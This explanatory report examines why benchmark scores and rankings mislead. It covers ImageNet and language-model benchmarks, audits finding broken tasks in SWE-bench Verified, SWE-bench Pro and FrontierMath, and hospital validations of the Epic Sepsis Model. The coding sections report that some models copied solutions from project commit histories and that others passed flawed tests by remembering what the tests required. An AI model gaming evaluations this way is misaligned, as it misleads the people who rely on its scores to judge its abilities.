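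The nine designs were landmarks from a long period, however, and most differed widely in accuracy. Models with similar accuracy are harder to rank. On Recht and colleagues' new ImageNet test, PNASNet dropped from first to third and NASNet rose from fourth to first, though only 0.4 points had separated them on the original test. Rankings can also look more stable than they are if the comparison lacks variety. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) examines a benchmark on which one model, ResNet-152, comes first on eight of ten datasets. It attributes this partly to the datasets being similar and the candidates being larger and smaller versions of the same designs.

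### When a better score predicts a worse result

Researchers call it "accuracy on the line" when models' accuracies on two datasets fall along a rising straight line, as they did for the old and new ImageNet tests. The relation does not always hold. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) trained 500 randomly chosen network designs from scratch on several datasets. Designs that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but they tended to do worse on one called Powerline.

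*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies the combination of many wrong labels and a shortcut as one cause. Suppose a model must sort handwritten digits into two classes, 25% of the recorded labels are wrong, and the ink colour matches the recorded label 85% of the time. A model that reads the shape scores 75%, and a model that reads the colour scores 85%. On new digits with correct labels and random colours, the shape model scores 100% and the colour model 50%. If only 5% of the original labels had been wrong, the shape model would have scored 95% on the original digits and beaten the colour model on both sets.

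In experiments with coloured digits, accuracy in the two settings also rose together when few labels were wrong and moved in opposite directions when many were. This reversal did not appear if training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. The COVID-19 datasets had both a strong shortcut and doubtful labels, so model rankings on them deserve little more trust than the scores.

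A ranking by accuracy may also be a poor guide to another ability. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares ImageNet accuracy with the ability to detect images unlike anything in training. The two tended to rise together up to an accuracy of about 76%, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that the correlation was −0.08, so accuracy was practically no help in choosing the best detector. Rankings can also change with the amount of training data. *PhysicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for engineering models, publishes separate rankings for each task and data size, and reports that rankings are least stable with small datasets, which are usual in engineering.

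### Language models and unequal preparation

ImageNet models normally trained on the same images, so differences in score reflected differences in method. Language models train on different and often undisclosed text, and some have seen far more material similar to a given test. Hardt compares them to students taking an exam, where a weaker student may simply have crammed better.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared how 24 benchmarks rank 61 models. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they agree no more than chance. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks put about 24% of pairs of models in opposite orders on average. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a τ of only 0.55.

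The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on each benchmark's practice examples before testing it. Average agreement between benchmarks rose to 0.76, with about 12% of model pairs ranked in opposite orders, and agreement among the mathematics benchmarks reached 0.84. Much of the disagreement therefore came from unequal preparation rather than differences in ability. Many newer benchmarks lack practice examples, and *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement with a method that doesn't need them.

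Combining many benchmarks into one ranking also lets weak models affect which strong model wins. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks. Model A beats B on two tasks and loses on one, so A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Two weak models then join, coming last on the first two tasks but placing between B and A on the third. A's average becomes 2 while B's remains 1.67, so B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

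Zhang and colleagues' method restores much of the stability seen on ImageNet, but it ranks models by their potential after extra training. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, mostly on multiple-choice questions, and needed 1,464 separately trained versions. Their ranking suits a company that plans to train a model further for its own task. A company that will use the model as it comes relies on the developer's preparation and has to test the candidates on its own work.

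## Coding and mathematics benchmarks found to contain errors

Companies choosing a language model to write software often start by comparing scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly cited these scores to show progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. In 2026, auditors found serious errors in this benchmark, its proposed replacement and a leading mathematics benchmark. Some errors raise scores and others lower them.

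### How SWE-bench Verified scores a model

Each task starts from an issue, usually a bug report, filed with one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the repair, and must produce a patch, a set of changes to the code. The benchmark's software applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in one set fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the other set passed before and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything they cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes. The developers who originally fixed the bug wrote the tests to check their own repair.

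The original SWE-bench, from 2023, had many unfair tests. In 2024, OpenAI hired 93 software developers to review 1,699 of its tasks, with three reviewing each task, and kept 500. *RoboBugBench* (2026) points out that this review measured whether tests wrongly reject good patches, but not whether they wrongly accept bad ones.

The review gave people confidence in the result. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) wrote that they were "confident" that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They inspected 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, and judged 14 of the 40 (35%) invalid. If that rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be invalid. If it also held for tasks that only one or two systems had solved, the figure would be 10%. They did warn that models had probably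 seen the projects in training.

### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a more thorough check. OpenAI ran its model o3 on each task 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of these, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

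In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required a detail that a correct patch need not have. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix happened to add a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails, although the name doesn't appear in the bug report. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For example, developers of a mathematics library fixed three bugs at once, but the task describes only one of them and the tests cover all three. The remaining seven tasks had other problems.

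Brand and Denain had tried to be strict, so that their estimate would be an upper limit. Their 10% implies that they applied the 35% rate to about 143 tasks, close to the 138 that OpenAI audited. The estimates differ mainly because OpenAI's reviewers found flaws in a much larger share of the hard tasks. With a sample of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the 35% rate is roughly 22% to 50%, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a separate audit by Wang, Xu and He, who found that the bug report and the developers' code change did not match in 13.6% of the benchmark's tasks.

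The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests reject every correct solution and the other 418 tasks are sound, a model that fixes every bug would score 83.6%. That is only 2.7 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%, so there was little room left to improve by solving tasks correctly.

A score above 84% is possible because flawed tests may not reject every correct solution. A model can guess the name of a function, and o3 may have passed some of the 82 flawed tasks in some of its 64 runs. If a perfect programmer met the hidden requirement by luck in a quarter of these tasks, the limit would be 87.7%. The points above 84% would still come from luck or prior knowledge of the tests' requirements. OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently, but any flaws there evidently did not stop o3 from passing.

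### Contamination

Language models may have been trained on questions or answers from SWE-bench Verified, a problem called contamination, because everything in the benchmark comes from public projects that developers commonly use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had considered almost impossible. One of them requires a setting called `edit_only`, which the bug report does not specify. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that a later version of the software had added a setting with that name. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months.

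OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the correct patch and 15 turns to elicit details that a model could only have learned in training. Another model judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not given the details away, and people reviewed the clearest cases. All three models could reproduce the original patch or exact wording for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the bug report and the changed lines of code when given only a task's identification number. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word.

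This shows that contamination occurred, but not how much it raised scores. OpenAI does not report what share of tasks each model could recite or how many points it gained from them. A model may also have memorized a patch that it could have written anyway. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models recalled the paths of the relevant files up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time for files from outside it. The difference suggests that exposure to the benchmark helped, but models did well on the other files too.

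Researchers disagree about whether hints in the bug reports are also a flaw. *Cross-Context Verification* cites an analysis by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that the issue text or comments contained the solution for 32.67% of successful patches. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often suggest a repair, so a realistic benchmark should include them. The hints matter if someone uses the score as evidence that models can diagnose bugs unaided. The 32.67% figure comes from a single combination of model and software.

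### Tests that accept wrong code

Weak tests give credit for wrong patches, whereas a contaminated model may still produce a correct one. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, strengthened the tests for about half of the 500 tasks. They first wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests did not reach, then generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to catch them. Of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading systems, 19.78% failed the new tests. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

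Strengthened tests can be unfair too. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that, before their main evaluation, Yu and colleagues found 53 tasks whose new tests depended on details of the original developers' patch. They revised or removed those tests. If they missed any, some of the 2,184 patches they rejected were correct. Other researchers using different methods have also found many wrong patches that passed, so the problem is real even if the 20% figure is uncertain.

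The net effect of the two kinds of error depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model correctly solves a share p of the tasks, the tests reject a share r of its correct patches, and they accept a share a of its wrong ones. Then:

measured score = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

The table uses invented error rates of r = 10% and a = 30%.

| Tasks solved correctly | Measured score | Error |
|---|---|---|
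| 40% | 54% | +14 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 87% | −8 points |

The same tests overrate the weak model and underrate the strong one. A true improvement from 40% to 95% appears as one from 54% to 87%, so the benchmark shows only 33 of the 55 points gained. The tests grade 15% of the middle model's patches wrongly, but its score is still correct because the errors cancel out. Real error rates vary between models, and contamination lowers r for any model that has memorized what the tests require.

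### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even a patch that fixes the bug may not be good enough to use. Maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge a proposed change into the official code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares their judgement with the automated tests. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, recruited four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025; 265 of these patches had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged. METR did not tell them who had written which patch.

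The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were noisy or their standards had changed. METR allows for this by dividing every merge rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. With this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged about half of the models' patches that had passed the tests, rather than between a third and a half. Averaged over the five models, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7.

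Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the benchmark does not claim to test. They rejected others because the patch broke other code or failed to fix the bug. When METR also accepted patches that a maintainer considered more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models' scores were still roughly half of their benchmark scores.

The models had a single attempt, whereas human developers normally revise their work after criticism, so the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. It also favored them somewhat, because METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, and newer models may do better. METR found weak evidence that merge rates were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this evidence disappeared when it looked only at models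 that had been the best available on release.

METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one task, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit. But with only 27 tasks, the true share of tasks with a valid patch among those that failed could be as high as 19%. In addition, OpenAI's engineers judged the tests, whereas the maintainers judged particular patches, and a patch that fails an unfair test may be bad for other reasons.

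### The replacement had similar faults

In its February post, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. Its evidence for the recommendation was that contamination was rarer and milder on SWE-bench Pro. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

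In July, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. Software agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4% of all tasks). In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. As in SWE-bench Verified, many tests were too strict or checked for things the description did not mention. Some descriptions were misleading, and some tests were so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

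These figures show that models can pass some broken tasks. A score of 80.3% means that a model passed about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count only 482 tasks were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Weak tests were the main fault in about 69 tasks, so the model passed at least 36 with some other main fault, such as an overly strict test. It may have guessed, remembered or found what the tests required. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

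Others have since repaired parts of the benchmark. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (October 2026) flagged 200 tasks, repaired some and discarded others, leaving 642 tasks in the benchmark. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (November 2026) describes another revision, which changed 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

### Wrong answers in mathematics and science

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that typically take a research mathematician hours to solve. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted them, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private to prevent contamination. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and software compares the answer with the official one.

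On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June, after people had checked the flagged problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Tier 4, the hardest group, had errors at nearly the same rate as the rest, in 19 of 50 problems.

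Errors in a mathematics answer key mostly lower scores, because a model that works out the right answer loses the point, and a model that makes a mistake is unlikely to arrive at the key's wrong answer. In image test sets, by contrast, a model can learn the labellers' habits and match their wrong labels. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board on the corrected version of FrontierMath, while the ranking stayed broadly the same. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it, which gives it an advantage over other developers.

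The largest corrections come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), physicists examined answers that automatic graders had marked wrong on several benchmarks. On three benchmarks built from public sources, they attributed 148 of 152 such cases to errors in the benchmark or the grader, and the other four to the model. After corrections, average scores on these benchmarks rose by 46 points, to between 85% and 95%.

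Part of such a rise can come from removing questions. Suppose a grader marks 40 of a model's 100 answers right, and reviewers then discard 50 flawed questions from the 60 it failed. The score rises from 40% to 80%, although the model has given no more correct answers. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* warns against comparing the old and new scores directly. Reviewers who examine only failures also cannot find wrong answers that a grader marked right. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified had the same limitation, since it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with. Such audits are good evidence that scores are too low in places, but they cannot show whether scores are too low overall.

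The grader can also be another language model. *Benchmarks Saturate When The Model Gets Smarter Than The Judge* (Ballon, 2026) describes the cleaning of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 problems that a mathematician reviewed twice by hand. As the problems became harder, mistakes by weaker graders increasingly hid real differences between the models. These mistakes can make a benchmark appear to have reached its limit when its problems could still distinguish between models.

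Researchers are still finding errors in older benchmarks. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports a December study by Yue and Vance, who ran 12 models on 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. The 63 wrong keys affect 1.2% of the questions, far below the rate in FrontierMath. But comparing models' answers reveals only errors that the models do not share.

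### What a single attempt leaves out

Scores can also understate ability even when every question and answer is correct, because benchmarks usually report one model's result from a single run. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. They calculated that always choosing the best model for each question would remove, on average, 54% of the errors made by the best single model. Also choosing the best of several attempts would raise this to 82%. They corrected for the winner's curse, which they found can inflate such estimates by up to 8.7% when each model has only a few runs.

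The score improves because only one attempt has to be right. A model that solves a problem half of the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts, but the user still has to recognise the right answer. Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that their 82% assumes a perfect judge that costs nothing. A programmer has no hidden tests to consult, and if she relies on weak tests of her own, extra attempts also give wrong patches more chances to pass. The 82% is therefore an upper limit on what better selection could achieve rather than a measure of what users get. All eleven researchers list the company Martian as an affiliation.

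A model's score also depends on its scaffold, the software that lets it open files, edit them and run commands. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1 scored 33% with Epoch's tools and 57.6% with the scaffold DeepSeek used. A poor score may therefore mean that the scaffold did not suit the model.

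### Who relied on the scores, and why the errors lasted

OpenAI says that its benchmark results inform decisions about safety and about which models to release. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, moved its public dashboard to SWE-bench Pro for what it called a clearer signal of advanced coding ability (*Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, found that benchmarks were also becoming more prominent in regulation, and called the trust in them disproportionate.

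SWE-bench Verified was in use for 18 months before OpenAI published its audit. One reason is that unfair tests are hard to notice while models are weak. If a model fixes 20% of the bugs and the tests reject a tenth of its correct patches, its score drops by two percentage points, and nearly all of its recorded failures are bugs it didn't fix. If it fixes 90%, its score drops by nine points, and almost half of its recorded failures are caused by the tests. OpenAI began its audit after progress had slowed and it wondered whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

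Audits are also expensive. Having six engineers review each of 138 tasks takes at least 828 reviews, and those tasks are little more than a quarter of one benchmark. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the makers of private benchmarks will spend too little on audits. Suppose an audit costs $200,000 and is worth $1 million to everyone who uses the scores, but the benchmark's maker receives only $100,000 of that value. The maker will not pay for the audit, even though users as a group would gain. This argument is theoretical, and Esposito and Zhang do not measure how much makers spend. Secrecy also makes errors harder to find, because the people who could find them in a private benchmark cannot see the questions.

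The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a post titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* appeared on the forum LessWrong. A contributor to the discussion reports auditing every task, finding 15–24% of them unsolvable, and getting no reply after telling the benchmark's maintainers. Despite OpenAI's audit, a November 2026 copy of Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still cites the estimate of 5–10%, although it also labels that benchmark "Flawed".

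Language models have made benchmarks easier to audit, as the work on FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro shows, but they find some kinds of error less reliably than others. In OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks, while agents did so in only 4.1%. Weak tests raise scores, so an audit that relies on agents may correct the errors that lower scores but miss many of those that raise them.

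## The Epic Sepsis Model in hospitals

Hospitals made little use of the COVID-19 image classifiers, but hundreds of US hospitals adopted a model that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals, and patients who receive antibiotics and fluids early are more likely to survive. Epic Systems, which makes the model, also sells the software in which hospitals keep patient records, and it had 41.3% of the inpatient market in 2025 (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*).

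Epic released version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, a logistic regression, in 2018. Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's demographic details, laboratory results, medication orders and other records to calculate a score from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score at which staff receive an alert, and Epic recommended a value from 5 to 8. According to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), Epic developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015 at three health systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

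Guidelines strongly recommend that hospitals screen patients for sepsis, and the Epic Sepsis Model came with software many hospitals already used. Health systems commonly install such tools without first testing them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026).

### Version 1 outside Epic's own tests

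Wong, Otles and colleagues examined 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The Epic Sepsis Model's AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 (about 12%) were sepsis cases, and missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 183 of the 843 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff would have had to respond to 38 alerts to find one such patient.

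Epic replied that the researchers had chosen too low a threshold, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But the hospital used that threshold, 6, and it was within Epic's recommended range. With a higher threshold, the model would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more than the 67% of sepsis cases it missed at 6. The AUROC would not have changed, because it is calculated across all thresholds.

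Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested version 1 at nine hospitals in one network and found AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72. The two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays, had the two lowest scores. The AUROC does not depend directly on how common a disease is, but hospitals with many sepsis cases tend to have sicker patients in general. When most patients have abnormal heart rates and blood tests, those about to develop sepsis stand out less.

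Patel and colleagues combined these studies with a third and calculated a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61–0.70). The evidence is narrower than the total of 922,754 stays suggests. Nine of the 11 entries come from one network and the other two from the same Michigan hospital, in overlapping periods, so the pool probably counts many stays twice. The average is also a poor guide to performance at any one hospital, because results vary so much. At the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied later, version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84.

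Alerts can also come too late to help. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Staff received an alert in 7,183 of them. In 31% of the visits with an alert, the patient had sepsis at some point during the stay, but in only 7.6% the sepsis began within six hours after the alert. In about half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

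### Suspected causes

One likely cause is how Epic labeled sepsis cases. It had identified them from hospital billing codes, which Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, considered too imprecise. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he said "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis," but did not call Epic's analysis wrong. Ostermayer and colleagues say instead that the original label relied on lactic acid measurements. Epic gives its documentation to customers but does not publish it, so such details are hard for outsiders to settle.

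Results from other hospitals suggest that the model's measured accuracy depends heavily on how sepsis is defined. A study by Cull and colleagues used diagnostic codes to define sepsis and found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, the top of Epic's range. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on the same patients under three established definitions. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. Epic's figure for version 1 could therefore have been accurate under its own definition and still misleading for a hospital that defined sepsis differently.

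The researchers also objected that Epic had timed the onset of sepsis by a physician's actions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. A model trained on such a label learns to predict when doctors will recognise sepsis. Patients whose sepsis they missed are counted as healthy, much as places where poaching went unrecorded were counted as safe.

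Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. At 10:15 the model takes the order into account, and its score rises from 3 to 8. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model appears to have given 45 minutes' warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis before the score rose. This would count as leakage through an illegitimate feature in Kapoor and Narayanan's scheme.

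Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of version 1's accuracy came from scores calculated after clinicians had acted. They used 77,582 stays at the Michigan hospital and took each patient's highest score up to a given moment. They treated orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate tests as signs that clinicians suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the definition of sepsis.

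| Predictions counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's result in the third row is no better than guessing, and that row is the closest to what Epic says the model is for. An Epic spokesperson said in a statement quoted by TechTarget that clinicians recognise many septic patients themselves, and that the model is meant to find the ones they might miss.

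Leakage explains only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Early in a stay, the hospital has less information about a patient, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51. As a rough estimate, the harder task accounts for 0.09 of the Epic model's 0.15 fall, and the Epic model's reliance on clinicians' decisions accounts for the other 0.06.

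Researchers also suspect that data from three health systems were too narrow for developing a national product. The patients in Houston, for example, were mostly Hispanic or Black and probably differed from those in Epic's data. External tests exposed the same problem in the imaging studies. But Epic initially developed version 2 on three health systems too, and that version has done considerably better elsewhere, so the small number of sites may have mattered less than the label and the predictors.

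### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It combines many decision trees trained to predict a label that follows the research definition of sepsis, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version.

Wong, Currey and colleagues followed version 2 in live use through 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own records. Each health system could choose its own alert threshold, so the researchers compared the systems at whatever score caught 60% of the sepsis cases.

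| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC per encounter | Threshold score | Specificity | Correct alarms, per encounter | Correct alarms, per prediction within four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 0.83 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 0.88 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 0.94 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 0.96 | 20% | 2% |

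Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and every threshold. It also seems to depend less on clinicians' decisions. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, its AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues also found no drop in AUROC under the research definition when they counted only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. However, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate test.

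The comparison nevertheless favoured version 2 in several ways. The hospitals had tuned version 2, and the researchers judged both versions by the definition of sepsis that version 2 had been trained on. Staff saw alerts only from version 2. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the definition, the alert can help cause the patient to be counted as having sepsis and the alert to be counted as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals introduced version 2, which suggests that this effect was small.

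The test also excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores until then. At Michigan this removed 30% of all sepsis cases. If these cases count as missed, the model caught 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of the hospital's sepsis cases instead of 60%. Excluding them is reasonable in a test of prediction, since the model had hardly any time to predict them, but it means the 60% figure overstates the share of a hospital's sepsis cases that the model catches.

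### Why a good AUROC can mean mostly false alarms

The Michigan figures show how a respectable AUROC can go with many false alarms. Of 10,000 patients, 4.1%, or 410, develop sepsis. The model catches 60% of them, which gives 246 correct alarms. The other 9,590 patients do not develop sepsis, but with a specificity of 0.83 the model flags 17% of them, or about 1,630. The positive predictive value is therefore 246 / (246 + 1,630), or 13%. In general:

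positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An AUROC of 0.82 means that, given one patient with sepsis and one without, the model will give the patient with sepsis the higher score about 82% of the time. A buyer could easily take it to mean that about four in five alarms will be correct. But on the ward there are 23 patients without sepsis for every one with it, so the share of correct alarms can be much lower.

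The share of alarms that are correct can therefore depend as much on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition, as on the model. With the same sensitivity and specificity, 3% of alarms would be correct in a hospital where 1% of patients develop sepsis, and 47% in a ward where 20% do. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC of the four systems, but a smaller share of its alarms were correct than in Oregon, where the AUROC was 0.07 lower and sepsis was more than three times as common. In Michigan, the model's specificity would have to rise from 0.83 to about 0.97 for half of its alarms to be correct while it still caught 60% of cases.

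The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alarm who stay free of sepsis, can make the model look better than it is. At Michigan it was 98%, but 96% of all patients there stayed free of sepsis. Ostermayer and colleagues simulated an alert that fired at random, and its negative predictive value was also 98%.

An alarm that is correct 13% of the time may still be useful, depending on how the hospital responds to it. The patients it flags have three times the average risk of sepsis, and a nurse can check them quickly. But giving antibiotics to all of them would mean treating between seven and eight patients for each one who develops sepsis.

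An AUROC also depends on which patients the researchers include. Dutta and colleagues studied 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and 68% were emergency visits by people who went home afterwards. Most of these people were at low risk, and ranking them below the seriously ill raises a model's AUROC. The AUROC was 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sepsis cases. Including many low-risk patients may also help explain the high scores at Emory and MetroHealth, where the typical encounter lasted only about five hours.

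### Counting patients or counting predictions

The 13% and the 2% for Michigan describe the same model at the same threshold. The 13% counts each encounter once, however often its score passes the threshold. The 2% includes every score above the threshold, and a score counts as correct only if sepsis begins within four hours.

In an invented example, two patients, Anna and Ben, each have a score above the threshold for ten hours. Anna develops sepsis at the end of those ten hours, 20 hours after she arrives, and Ben never develops it. With a new score every 15 minutes, each patient has 40 high scores. Counted per patient, one of the two alarms is correct, or 50%. Counted per prediction, only Anna's last 16 scores, from the four hours before sepsis, are correct, which is 16 of 80, or 20%.

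The better way to count depends on how a hospital uses the model. Counting per patient leaves out the repeated alarms about Ben that would wear out the staff. Counting per prediction treats Anna's first 24 high scores as mistakes, although the hospital wanted an early warning. A hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watchlist can reasonably count per patient. If it interrupts doctors every time the score is high, counting per prediction is closer to what they experience. Doctors would have to evaluate 69 alarms at Michigan, and 24 at Emory, for each one followed by sepsis within four hours.

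Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the untuned version 2 both per patient and per prediction in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Their preprint covers 31,951 encounters at three hospitals around Boston, where the model ran with its output hidden from clinicians. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alarms were correct. Per prediction, with eight hours allowed for sepsis to develop, the AUROC was 0.62 and 4% of alarms were correct.

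Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual per-patient evaluation overstates the model's accuracy. It doesn't count false alarms about septic patients outside the hours just before onset, and patients without sepsis typically go home within five hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm about them. To spare their staff, hospitals often mute further alerts for some hours after the first one. When the researchers simulated this muting, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later, useful ones.

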